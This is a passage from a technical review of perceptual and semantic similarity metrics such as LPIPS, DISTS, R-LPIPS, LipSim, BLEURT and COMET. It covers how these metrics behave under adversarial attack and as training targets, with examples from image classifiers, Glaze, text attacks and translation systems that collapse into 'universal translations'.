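PAT more than doubled the best earlier result on attacks left out of training. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the attack images to explain why. Pixel distances vary widely between attack types, so a pixel cap loose enough to include all of them would be too loose to train with. LPIPS gives similar distances to attacks that are similarly visible, so one moderate bound covers them all. On CIFAR-10, PAT did better than training on the test attacks themselves (27.8% compared with 21.4%), in a quarter of the time.

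In the last column, LPA limited by an AlexNet distance of 0.5 left every classifier with almost no accuracy. When LPA measured distance with the classifier's own activations instead, the classifier in the fourth row kept between 40% and 54% of its answers, depending on how the attack returned images to the ball. This is partly because the limit allows little change in the activations that the classifier uses to compute its label. But a mismatch between the training and attack metrics can't fully explain the near-zero accuracy, because the classifier trained with the AlexNet distance did no better against LPA. PAT made classifiers robust to several attacks that fall mostly inside an LPIPS ball, but not to a thorough search of the ball.

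### Whether people could see the changes

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the metric against human judgments. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw a photograph and an altered copy, in either order, for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. They then said whether the two images were the same. The researchers collected 14,000 judgments on 2,800 pairs. When the two images were identical, workers answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

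| LPIPS bound | PPGD: people saw a difference | LPA: people saw a difference | PPGD: success rate | LPA: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 14% | 47.9% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 27% | 68.6% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 91.8% | 100.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues base their conclusion on a different number. Across all the types of attack and sizes of bound, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference. That is strong support for using LPIPS to compare attacks, but LPIPS looks worse as a constraint. At a bound of 0.5, people noticed the change three times as often when the stronger optimizer, LPA, had made it than when PPGD had. Some of this gap may come from PPGD leaving part of its budget unused, since a bound only sets a maximum distance. Even so, the bound alone didn't determine how visible the result would be. Laidlaw and colleagues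 call LPA's images imperceptible, which is hard to reconcile with people reporting a difference in 27% of answers when they had only one second per image.

### What PAT assumes about blind spots

PAT depends on LPIPS neither underestimating nor overestimating visible differences. If LPIPS underestimates a difference so much that the ball around a photograph contains a picture of something else, training pushes the classifier to give that picture the photograph's label. If LPIPS overestimates an invisible change so much that it falls outside the ball, the classifier never trains on that change and may remain vulnerable to it. Kettunen and colleagues had produced both kinds of error on purpose. The five test attacks give some evidence that LPIPS rarely overestimates familiar changes, but none of them was designed to maximize the LPIPS distance.

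Training can tolerate such errors better than a content filter or an image editor can. A few mislabeled images among many thousands lower accuracy slightly, and the attack inside PAT is meant to produce a wrong label, which usually doesn't require a visible change. Attack A1 was harsher because its objective rewarded moving toward a different picture.

However, this protection should weaken as the training succeeds. If a classifier became immune to every invisible change, the only images in the ball that could still fool it would be ones that people see as different. The inner search would then find visible differences that LPIPS misses, and the classifier would train on them. The 27% figure fits this account, because the attacks in the human study targeted classifiers already hardened against them, but the study did not include undefended classifiers for comparison. PAT's lower accuracy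 on unaltered images could also result from this, though training with an $L_2$ cap lowers accuracy nearly as much.

### Which metrics lead back to the original

Ding and colleagues tested whether minimizing a metric's distance to a reference image recovers that image, starting once from a JPEG-compressed copy and once from pure noise. Four metrics that lose no information led back to the reference: MS-SSIM, PAMSE, NLPD and DISTS. The first three compare pixels or simple transformations of them. DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) is a learned metric that the same four researchers had introduced in *Image Quality Assessment* (2020). It compares the structure and texture of feature maps from a modified VGG network.

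Three other learned metrics, GTI-CNN, DeepIQA and PieAPP, failed because they discard too much information. For example, GTI-CNN's network repeatedly filters the image, drops some of the positions and sets negative values to zero to make it insensitive to small shifts and rotations. LPIPS gave intermediate results in *Image Quality Assessment*, recovering most of the structure but leaving visible artifacts. A JPEG copy is a better starting point for the search than noise because it already has roughly the right brightness everywhere.

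Ding and colleagues conclude that a metric should have a unique optimum, so that only the reference itself gets a distance of zero. This is a sensible requirement for a training target, but it isn't enough for a constraint. A constraint allows every image with a distance up to $\varepsilon$, so its strictness depends on how quickly the distance grows as an image moves away from the reference. A metric with a unique optimum could still barely increase in thousands of directions. DISTS is also designed to accept one patch of grass in place of another. That suits photographs, but it could miss important changes where the exact pattern carries information, as in a medical scan.

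### Eleven metrics as training targets

After dropping the metrics that did badly and those with near-identical designs, Ding and colleagues kept eleven: LPIPS, DISTS and nine that don't use deep networks (mean absolute error (MAE), MS-SSIM, VIF, CW-SSIM, MAD, FSIM, GMSD, VSI and NLPD). They trained 44 networks, one for each metric on each of four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small images (super-resolution) and compression. Each network trained first on MAE, then on its assigned metric. Twenty-five people then compared the outputs in pairs, with the original in view, and chose the better one.

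The scores below come from a Bradley-Terry model, which converts such choices into a scale. If two metrics' scores differ by $\Delta$, the model predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$.

| Training target | Noise removal | Blur removal | Super-resolution | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTS | 0.39 | 3.23 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| LPIPS | 0.45 | 3.10 | 1.88 | 2.35 |
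| MS-SSIM | 0.70 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| MAE | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.53 |
| GMSD | −2.04 | −2.75 | −1.85 | −2.06 |

DISTS and LPIPS were the top two metrics in every task except noise removal. The gap between LPIPS and MAE implies that people would prefer the LPIPS output to the MAE output about 95% of the time for blur and about 45% of the time for noise. Networks trained on LPIPS or DISTS kept fine detail but sometimes left noise in smooth areas, where it scores as plausible texture on both metrics.

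Each of the weaker metrics produced different artifacts when used for training. GMSD, FSIM and VSI depend heavily on the strength of local edges, and networks trained on them produced halos and ripples with the right edge statistics. GMSD also doesn't measure brightness, and its outputs were too dark. Training on VIF exaggerated contrast, and training on MAD produced white dots. Ding and colleagues compare such images to adversarial examples in reverse, because they look visibly worse but still score well on the metric. These are missed differences, and ordinary training produced them without an adversary.

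A metric's own scores were almost no help in predicting how well it would work as a training target. In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric ranked first on that metric. Agreement with human ratings was also a poor predictor. MS-SSIM predicts ratings in the standard databases far better than MAE does, yet training on it brought no statistically significant gain over MAE in any task. The recovery test was a somewhat better predictor. In *Image Quality Assessment*, GMSD had failed badly when the search started from noise, and here it came last or second to last every time. But NLPD finished no higher than fifth, even though it had recovered the reference.

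### Raising the score while lowering the quality

Ding and colleagues compared LPIPS only with other training targets. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, compared it with leaving the image unaltered. They trained a single small network (32,707 weights) to alter all images before JPEG compression so that the compressed result would score better against the original. They used a differentiable imitation of JPEG for training, but scores also improved with real JPEG. At one quality setting, the LPIPS score improved by 19% on average and the DISTS score by 6%.

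Then 531 people compared altered and unaltered versions of several images. LPIPS rated the altered version as better in 90.0% of cases, but people chose it in only 32.2%. For DISTS, the figures were 73.8% and 22.4%, and for VIF 76.3% and 1.3%. Siniukov and colleagues picked the pairs themselves, so these percentages may not hold for images in general, but all three metrics clearly rated the altered version as better more often than people did.

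Both results can be true. A blurred photograph is so far from its original that optimizing even a rough metric improves it. An ordinary JPEG leaves less room for real improvement, especially when the network can only change the image before compression, so more of the gain in score has to come from errors in the metric. This explanation is a guess, since neither experiment tested it.

Siniukov and colleagues also looked for ways to detect the manipulation. PSNR and SSIM worked best because their scores dropped when the network raised another metric's score. DISTS scores didn't reveal the manipulation of LPIPS, possibly because the two metrics have similar designs. A second metric is thus a useful check only if it has different weaknesses, even if, like PSNR and SSIM, it is old and agrees poorly with human judgments. Developers of compression software have a motive to manipulate metrics, and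 the AV1 video format already had an option that processes frames to raise their score on VMAF, a popular video metric.

### Glaze and its LPIPS budget

In March 2023 an LPIPS limit reached the public in Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago. It alters digital artwork so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe three steps. The program picks a target style $T$ unlike the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's. An image generator redraws the artwork $x$ in that style, giving $\Omega(x,T)$. An optimizer then looks for a slight change $\delta$ that makes the artwork resemble the redrawn version in the features $\Phi$ that image generators use:

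$$\min_\delta\;\left\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\right\|_2^2+\alpha\max\left(\text{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)-p,\;0\right)$$

This is the same kind of penalty as in LPA, with a budget $p$ in place of $\varepsilon$. The limit is soft because, with a fixed $\alpha$, the optimizer will go over budget whenever the improvement in the first term is larger than the penalty.

Shan and colleagues set $p=0.05$ after showing 1,156 artists three pairs each of original and altered works. At that level, more than 92% were willing to post the altered version on their own websites, compared with 94.3% at $p=0.03$. At $p=0.2$, where the changes are plainly visible, 32.8% were still willing. Raising $p$ from 0.05 to 0.2 added little protection. Artists rated the defense as successful in 93.3% of cases at 0.05 and in 96.1% at 0.2, compared with 4.6% for unaltered art.

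The 92% comes from asking artists whether they would post the picture, so it doesn't show that changes at 0.05 are invisible. Several explained that they would give up some quality to keep their style from being copied, and over 80% said they already used watermarks or low resolution, which are more disruptive. So the survey supports 0.05 as a level of change artists would accept for protection, but it is much weaker evidence of how well LPIPS tracks what people see.

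The same budget can also produce more visible changes on some pictures than on others. Glaze's designers warn on its website that the changes are more visible on art with flat colors and smooth backgrounds, although version 2.0 reduced the problem. This is consistent with Ding and colleagues' experiment, in which LPIPS allowed noise in smooth areas, as one would expect from a metric that treats faint noise as texture.

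Artists had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, and its home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, now offers version 2.2. The protection has since been weakened because other programs can remove Glaze's changes, which follow patterns that recur from image to image, according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025). Removing the changes defeats the disguise, but it doesn't show that the LPIPS budget failed to limit visible damage. If the budget does fail, the artist can see the damage before posting the picture, whereas automated training such as PAT has no such check.

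## 2023: Attacks on many image metrics and the first metrics trained to resist them

Kettunen and colleagues had attacked only LPIPS and their own replacement for it. In 2023 Ghildyal and Liu tested 19 metrics, counting variants separately. Five were older, hand-designed measures such as pixel distance and SSIM, and the rest were learned. Changes too small for most people to notice could cause errors in all 19. That year, a group at New York University released two metrics trained to resist such changes, R-LPIPS and LipSim. The resistance of R-LPIPS has been shown only in experiments, while LipSim comes with a mathematical guarantee.

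### Reversing judgments on which everyone agrees

Ghildyal and Liu took the BAPPS triplets and kept the 12,227 on which all the judges had picked the same version. They then changed the preferred version slightly until the metric ranked it as farther from the reference than the other one. With $s_{\text{near}}$ for the distance from the reference to the preferred version and $s_{\text{far}}$ for the distance to the other, the attack increases

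$$\left(\frac{s_{\text{near}}}{s_{\text{near}}+s_{\text{far}}}\right)^2$$

and the ranking flips when the fraction inside the brackets passes one half.

The main attack followed the metric's gradient for 30 small steps and could change each color value by just under 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Another attack changed a single pixel and needed only the metric's scores. The flip rates below are shares of the triplets that the metric ranked correctly before the attack. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of all triplets that the metric still ranked correctly after the gradient attack.

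| Metric | Agreed with people | Flipped by gradient attack | Flipped by one pixel | Still correct after gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 79.7% | 24% | 43% | 61% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% | 38% |
| WaDIQaM-FR (learned) | 83.3% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% | 11% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% | 20% |
| DISTS (learned) | 91.3% | 21% | 67% | 72% |

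LPIPS with AlexNet was the most accurate of the six metrics on unaltered images, but under attack it did worse than plain pixel distance. DISTS was almost as accurate and was the most robust to the gradient attack, though not to the single-pixel attack. A metric's accuracy on unaltered images is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness.

A flip rate also depends on how close the two versions' scores were before the attack. On images from a compression contest, the gradient attack flipped 99.5% of pixel distance's correct rankings. On another dataset with images of the same size, it flipped 6.1%. Pixel distance is a fixed formula, so the difference must come from the images. Many of the contest pairs were probably near ties, which a tiny change can reverse under any metric. Flip rates are useful for comparing metrics on the same triplets, but they don't measure how easily a metric fails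 in general.

Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were invisible, but did not run a test with viewers. A single altered pixel may well be visible in a 64 × 64 patch, but it would hardly change anyone's judgment of which version is closer.

All these flips are false differences, which break stay-away constraints. Ghildyal and Liu also ran the attack in reverse on LPIPS with AlexNet, altering the version that everyone had rejected until LPIPS ranked it as closer to the reference. This worked on 59.9% of the triplets that LPIPS had ranked correctly, with changes about as small as before. These flips are missed differences, which break stay-close constraints. However, the rejected version was still a damaged copy of the reference, so the difference LPIPS missed was much smaller than in attack A1, where the image moved toward an unrelated photograph.

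### Attacks that carry over from LPIPS

An attacker may not know which metric a filter uses. Ghildyal and Liu therefore built attack images against LPIPS with AlexNet and tried them on the other 18 metrics. They first used an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of recoloring them. It flipped 4,658 rankings, of which they kept the 2,726 with the least visible changes. Then they added ten steps of the gradient attack. Some of the results:

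| Metric | Agreed with people | Flipped by shifted pixels | Flipped by both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 77% | 4% | 9% |
| SSIM | 77% | 4% | 16% |
| ST-LPIPS with AlexNet | 91% | 4% | 8% |
| DISTS | 89% | 6% | 21% |
| E-LPIPS | 90% | 21% | 26% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 85% | 6% | 28% |
| PIM-5 | 90% | 31% | 35% |

On average, the five hand-designed metrics agreed with people on 74% of these triplets, and the combined attack flipped 12% of their correct rankings. The 13 learned metrics agreed with people on 86% on average, but the attack flipped 22% of their correct rankings. Ghildyal and Liu conclude that learned metrics, although more accurate, may not be more robust than the older ones.

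This comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned metrics, because an attack designed for one neural network tends to work better on other networks than on a simple formula. ST-LPIPS, the shift-tolerant version of LPIPS that Ghildyal and Liu built in 2022, is an exception, as it was among the most accurate metrics and among the least affected. But when they attacked ST-LPIPS directly, on small images from another dataset, they flipped 82% of its correct rankings, close to the 85% for LPIPS. Its low rate in the table is mostly because the attack was designed for a different metric.

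E-LPIPS had mixed results. Shifting pixels fooled E-LPIPS more often than LPIPS with VGG, which is odd for a metric that averages over random shifts. E-LPIPS did better than LPIPS with VGG when 20 gradient steps were added instead of ten (33% flipped, compared with 43%), and also on larger images (1.4%, compared with 11.4%). Ghildyal and Liu did not attack E-LPIPS directly, so these figures don't show how much of its strength under attack A1 came from confusing the optimizer.

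The transfer results partly support checking outputs with a second metric, as Siniukov and colleagues had tried. Between 7% and 35% of rankings flipped on a metric the attack hadn't targeted, so a second metric would often reveal the problem. That advantage disappears if the optimizer has access to both metrics, because it can then search for changes that exploit both.

### R-LPIPS: adversarial training on human judgments

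*R-LPIPS* keeps the LPIPS formula and retrains its channel weights under attack. Let $x$ be a BAPPS reference, $x_0$ and $x_1$ the two altered versions, and $h$ the human preference between them as a number from 0 to 1. LPIPS with channel weights $w$ gives the distance $d_w$, and a small network $g_\theta$ turns the two distances into a prediction of $h$. With $\ell$ for the error of that prediction (cross-entropy), training solves

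$$\min_{\theta,w}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(g_\theta(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)),\,h\big)$$

The inner step looks for the small change $\delta$ that makes the prediction worst. It raises the distance of $x_0$ if people preferred $x_0$ and lowers it if they preferred $x_1$. Training therefore covers both false and missed differences that need only a small change. The outer step adjusts the weights to withstand the attack, but AlexNet itself stays frozen.

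The gain was modest. Averaged over the six parts of BAPPS, R-LPIPS scored 69.2% on unaltered images, compared with 69.8% for LPIPS. When an attacker could change each color value of $x_0$ by up to 8 steps out of 255, R-LPIPS scored 62.4% and LPIPS 59.9%. When the attacker changed both versions, R-LPIPS scored 62.5% and LPIPS 58.7%.

Even the LPIPS score looks too high for a strong attack. An attack that reversed every ranking would leave LPIPS with about 30%, because LPIPS would pick the version that most people rejected. Ghildyal and Liu had flipped 78% of its correct rankings with half the budget, on triplets that should have been harder to flip. The R-LPIPS scores probably reflect a weak attack too. In 2025, Croce and colleagues ran a stronger one, again with half the budget, that left R-LPIPS correct on 7.0% of BAPPS triplets.

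In a second experiment, whose results looked more impressive, the researchers altered photographs by at most 0.05 per color value to move their LPIPS features as far as possible. The changes were barely visible, but nearly all the altered images were more than 0.5 from their originals under LPIPS. The same images had very small distances under R-LPIPS, and R-LPIPS distances stayed well below 0.5 even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS itself.

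But the two metrics may have different scales. If training halved every channel weight, all distances would fall to a quarter while every ranking stayed the same, and $g_\theta$ could learn to compensate. A small distance on attacked images is reassuring only if it is small compared with the distances between different photographs. Kettunen and colleagues had reported that comparison for E-LPIPS, but the R-LPIPS paper doesn't.

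The same problem affects the one experiment that used R-LPIPS as a limit. The researchers repeated the perceptual attacks of Laidlaw and colleagues with R-LPIPS in place of LPIPS, keeping the bound at 0.5. Against the stronger attack, LPA, the accuracy of a classifier hardened with the AlexNet distance fell from 9.8% to 0.2%. They present this as a more powerful attack whose changes people can't see, and print examples. It could equally mean that a bound of 0.5 is looser under R-LPIPS. A looser bound helps an attacker, but it would also give the optimizer more room in an image editor if an engineer swapped in R-LPIPS without resetting the threshold.

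### LipSim: a metric with a guarantee

The R-LPIPS researchers named the lack of theoretical guarantees as a drawback. A few months later the same five people, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, presented a metric that has one. It rests on a 1-Lipschitz network, meaning a network $f$ whose output can't move more than its input does:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2$$

If no layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network. LipSim uses layers of the form

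$$x\;\mapsto\;x-2W D^{-1}\sigma(W^\top x+b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that scales the update down enough to prevent stretching. There are 20 convolutional layers of this kind and 7 fully connected ones.

The last step rescales the output to length one, as cosine similarity requires. Rescaling can break the guarantee, because it pushes very short vectors apart. LipSim therefore adds a constant vector to make the output longer, and gives no answer if the length is still below one, which never happened on NIGHTS.

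A network built this way can't simply copy DreamSim's three networks, because they have no limit on how much they stretch distances. Ghazanfari and colleagues instead used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. They first trained the student to match DreamSim's embeddings of ImageNet photographs, then trained it on the human judgments in NIGHTS. The second stage used a hinge loss, which penalizes the network unless the two distances in a triplet differ by at least a set margin. LipSim used margins between 0.2 and 0.5, compared with DreamSim's 0.05, because a wider gap is harder for an attacker to close.

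### Deriving the certificate

Take a reference $x$ and two versions of it, $x_{\text{near}}$ and $x_{\text{far}}$, named for how LipSim ranks them. Since every embedding has length one, the distance is $d(x,y)=1-\langle f(x),f(y)\rangle$. The gap between the two distances is then

$$M=d(x,x_{\text{far}})-d(x,x_{\text{near}})=\langle f(x),\,f(x_{\text{near}})-f(x_{\text{far}})\rangle$$

Now an attacker adds $\delta$ to the reference, with $\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$. The new gap is

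$$M'=M+\langle f(x+\delta)-f(x),\,f(x_{\text{near}})-f(x_{\text{far}})\rangle$$

An inner product can't be larger in size than the product of the two lengths, and the first vector is no longer than $\varepsilon$, so

$$M'\ge M-\varepsilon\,\|f(x_{\text{near}})-f(x_{\text{far}})\|_2$$

The ranking cannot flip while the right-hand side is positive. This holds for every $\varepsilon$ below the certified radius

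$$R=\frac{M}{\|f(x_{\text{near}})-f(x_{\text{far}})\|_2}$$

Suppose the reference has a similarity of 0.98 to one version and 0.90 to the other, and the embeddings of the two versions are 0.4 apart. The gap is 0.08, so the certified radius is 0.08/0.4 = 0.2. Allowing each distance to move by $\varepsilon$ independently would give a cruder bound, with a radius of only 0.04. The first bound is better because the same change to the reference affects both distances, almost equally when the two versions have similar embeddings.

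The radius is a Euclidean length, with color values running from 0 to 1. Ghazanfari and colleagues report the share of NIGHTS triplets that LipSim ranks correctly and that no change of a given length can flip:

| Training margin | No attack | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

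Within a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one color value by 36 steps out of 255, or 1,296 values by one step each. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 color image by one step produces a change of length 388/255, more than three times the largest radius in the table. The certified changes are therefore far smaller than anything a person would notice. The guarantee also reduces accuracy, since DreamSim scores higher than LipSim without an attack, at 96.2%. On BAPPS, which LipSim never trained on, the certified share at 36/255 was about 31%.

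Actual attacks did much less damage than the certificate allows for. Attacks of length 0.5 lowered the score of the version trained with a margin of 0.2 from 85.6% to 82.9%, while DreamSim fell to 46.3%. But such results hold only until someone finds a better attack. When each color value could change by 0.03, LipSim scored 75.3% under a standard gradient attack but only 15.2% under a more careful one called APGD. When Croce and colleagues re-tested LipSim on NIGHTS with a budget of 4 steps out of 255, the most robust version fell to 32.8%. The main advantage of the certified figures is that no future attack can lower them, although the radii are small.

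### What LipSim guarantees for a content filter

The Lipschitz condition also limits false differences directly, which is what a stay-away constraint needs. For embeddings of length one, the distance equals half the squared length between them, so

$$d(x,x+\delta)=\tfrac12\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2\le\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2$$

If a filter rejects everything within $\tau=0.1$ of a forbidden picture, an altered copy of that picture can pass only if the change $\delta$ has length $\|\delta\|_2$ of at least $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.45$. Ghazanfari and colleagues prove a weaker bound, $\|\delta\|_2$, which also applies when the altered copy is compared with a picture other than the original.

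They tested this on 500 photographs by searching for changes of length 1 that moved the embedding as far as possible. DreamSim's distance between a photograph and its near-identical copy rose to about 0.6 on average, a distance it also gives to plainly different pictures. LipSim's distances stayed close to zero, well below the 0.5 that the bound allows. This is an improvement for a content filter, but an attacker can easily make changes longer than 0.45 that aren't obvious.

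### Stay-close constraints and large moves

The Lipschitz condition limits how fast the measured distance can grow, but a stay-close constraint works only if the distance also grows enough when the picture changes substantially. A network that gave every image the same embedding would satisfy the Lipschitz condition, and a constraint built on it would allow any change. Training on DreamSim and on human judgments keeps LipSim from doing this, but the proof doesn't rule out large changes that LipSim scores as small.

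Training may even have added one. During distillation, the student also received copies of each photograph with altered brightness, contrast, hue and saturation, and learned to give them the embedding that DreamSim gave the original. Ghazanfari and colleagues wanted the metric to depend more on content than on color. That suits image search, but an image editing system that must preserve the color of a product or uniform would need a separate color check.

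LipSim provides some protection against small changes. If it correctly places a different picture at a distance of $\varepsilon+m$ from the original, where $\varepsilon$ is the limit, then any change that brings the picture within the limit must have a Euclidean length of at least $m$. But an optimizer that can rewrite the whole image can make much larger changes. Two pictures whose color values typically differ by a quarter of the range are 97 apart, more than 200 times the largest radius in the table. Over such distances the Lipschitz bound rules nothing out, because two embeddings of length one are never more than 2 apart.

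R-LPIPS is also trained against small attacks, and its weights can only amplify or suppress what AlexNet already detects. If two pictures produce the same activations in all five layers, their distance is zero for any choice of weights. Neither paper ran a test like attack A1.

In 2018, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* reported a set of visibly different images for which an ImageNet classifier gave exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 classes. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and adjusted it until one layer of a network responded almost as it did to a photograph. They then asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. When the match was at a late layer, people did little better than chance, although the network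 still recognized the images. A metric that compared only this layer would give such an image a distance near zero from the photograph.

Images matched at early layers remained recognizable. This favors LPIPS and R-LPIPS, which include early layers, over LipSim, which compares only the final embedding.

In these experiments, late-layer images from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognize than those from ordinary networks, but still harder than natural photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness to small attacks and how recognizable the images were. So the metric with the best robust accuracy isn't necessarily the best one for a stay-close constraint.

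Training for robustness can also make missed differences worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable than ordinary classifiers to changes that alter what the image shows but leave the classifier's label the same. A likely reason is that training teaches the network to ignore everything within the budget, including real changes. The risk should be low at the budgets used for R-LPIPS, where few changes to a photograph could alter its content, but it would grow if engineers raised the budget to cover larger moves.

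Combining different networks may be more promising. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched images to late layers of several networks at once and obtained recognizable, natural-looking pictures, which matching a single network did not produce. Large changes that several networks all miss are apparently harder to find than large changes that one network misses. LipSim lost this advantage when it distilled DreamSim's three networks into one.

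## 2020 to 2026: Text and speech systems optimized against similarity scores

An attacker can change an image imperceptibly, but a reader can see any change to a sentence. A constraint on altered text must therefore keep it close to the original in meaning, usually by requiring a minimum cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two texts.

### Sentence-similarity thresholds

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs that attack text classifiers, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both replace words in a review with near-synonyms until the classifier changes its label, such as from positive to negative. They accept a replacement only if the embeddings of the two words are close enough. TextFooler also requires the embedding of the whole new text to stay close to the original's. Its encoder's scores correlate at 0.78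 with human ratings on a standard benchmark of sentence similarity.

These limits allowed many changes in meaning. For example, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues asked people whether such changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the standard. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked people how "similar" the two texts were, and people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reported similar problems with most of the attacks it tested. The attacks fooled the classifiers, but the language was often unnatural and the original label no longer fit properly.

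Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds, 0.90 for words and 0.98 for whole texts, and added a grammar checker. The average rating rose to about 4 on all three datasets that people judged, while TextFooler's success rate on those datasets fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. A stricter threshold helps only if acceptable outputs score higher than bad ones, which was mostly true here.

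The word threshold caused most of the drop in success rate. Without it, the rate rose back to between 53% and 87% on five datasets, even though every rewrite still had a sentence similarity of at least 0.98. Changing one word in a long review probably moves the embedding of the whole text very little, even when it changes the meaning a lot.

The stricter limits also worked against a more thorough search. GeneticAttack's search method queried the classifier about 160 times as often as TextFooler's, yet it raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%, and the meaning ratings stayed at about 4.1. But both methods can only swap words for near-synonyms, which leaves few candidates to exploit, while a translation model can output any sentence.

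### BLEURT and the hotel sentence

Software usually grades a translation by comparing it with a human one, called the reference. The traditional metric, BLEU, counts the word sequences they share. BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings, and they match human judgments better than BLEU does. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems to score well on these and several other metrics, to see how optimizing for each one would affect the translations.

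They used minimum risk training. Ordinary training makes the reference translation more probable, word by word. In minimum risk training, the model produces several candidate translations of each sentence (12 in this case), the metric scores them, and the model minimizes its expected error:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{\hat{y}\in\mathcal{Y}(x)}P(\hat{y}\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y},y)$$

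Here $x$ is the source sentence, $y$ the reference, $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ the set of candidates, and $\Delta$ an error that shrinks as the metric's score rises. Each step shifts probability from low-scoring candidates to high-scoring ones without needing the metric's gradient.

The table shows how four metrics changed for English-to-German translation when training raised one metric to its peak. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words, and BARTScore uses the probability a language model assigns to the text. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

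| Metric optimized | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15.0% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |

The system trained on BLEURT had largely stopped translating. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, it output the same garbled German praise of a hotel's location and staff 689 times, and a version differing by one capital letter 386 times. BLEURT scores this sentence 0.87 when the reference is "123" and 0.83 when it is "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call it a universal translation. In the terms used for images, it is a missed difference from every reference. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (Caglayan et al., 2020) had already reported that a single sentence could score surprisingly high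 when submitted for a whole test set.

Yan and colleagues also measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy. The references had an entropy of 11.55, or $\log_2 3003$, the value for 3,003 different sentences. The BLEURT system's outputs had an entropy of 6.58, the value for about 96 equally common sentences.

They suggest two causes. The first is biased training data. The English-German corpus contains many hotel reviews with similar meanings, so a translation model easily produces such sentences. BLEURT's training data come from similar sources, which may be why it doesn't penalize them. The second is the design of the metric. BARTScore rewards text to which a language model assigns high probability, which favors easy repetition, and the German-to-English system trained on it output long strings of "Mallorca!". The first explanation is consistent with BLEURT causing no such collapse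 in the three directions into English.

Their remedy was to restore information about individual words. Mixing minimum risk training with the ordinary word-by-word loss, at a weight of 40% or 60%, kept BLEU and BERTScore steady while the learned metrics improved. Training on BLEURT and BERTScore together also prevented the collapse. So did training on BLEURT and COMET together, although both of those metrics judge whole sentences. In both cases the entropy returned to 11.55.

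### COMET under a different search

Training with BERTScore and COMET stayed stable in these experiments. BLEU dropped during training with COMET, but Yan and colleagues suggest this may only mean that the system chose different words with the same meaning. They also warn that stable training doesn't prove a metric robust, because several metrics can share a flaw.

COMET has flaws. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) sampled many translations of each sentence and used COMET to choose among them. In many cases, the chosen translation contained the wrong numbers or names. According to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), even an empty translation gets a score above zero.

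Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, then found a universal translation for a later version of COMET than the one Yan and colleagues trained on. They first optimized an embedding to score well against 2,074 English-Japanese sentence pairs and decoded it into a fluent but irrelevant sentence. Then they revised the sentence one token at a time, trying all 250,000 vocabulary entries and keeping the best. After 140 replacements, the text was a nonsensical mixture of Japanese, Czech and symbols. On a new test set, its average COMET score was 79.1, compared with 71.4 for translations by the M2M100 system.

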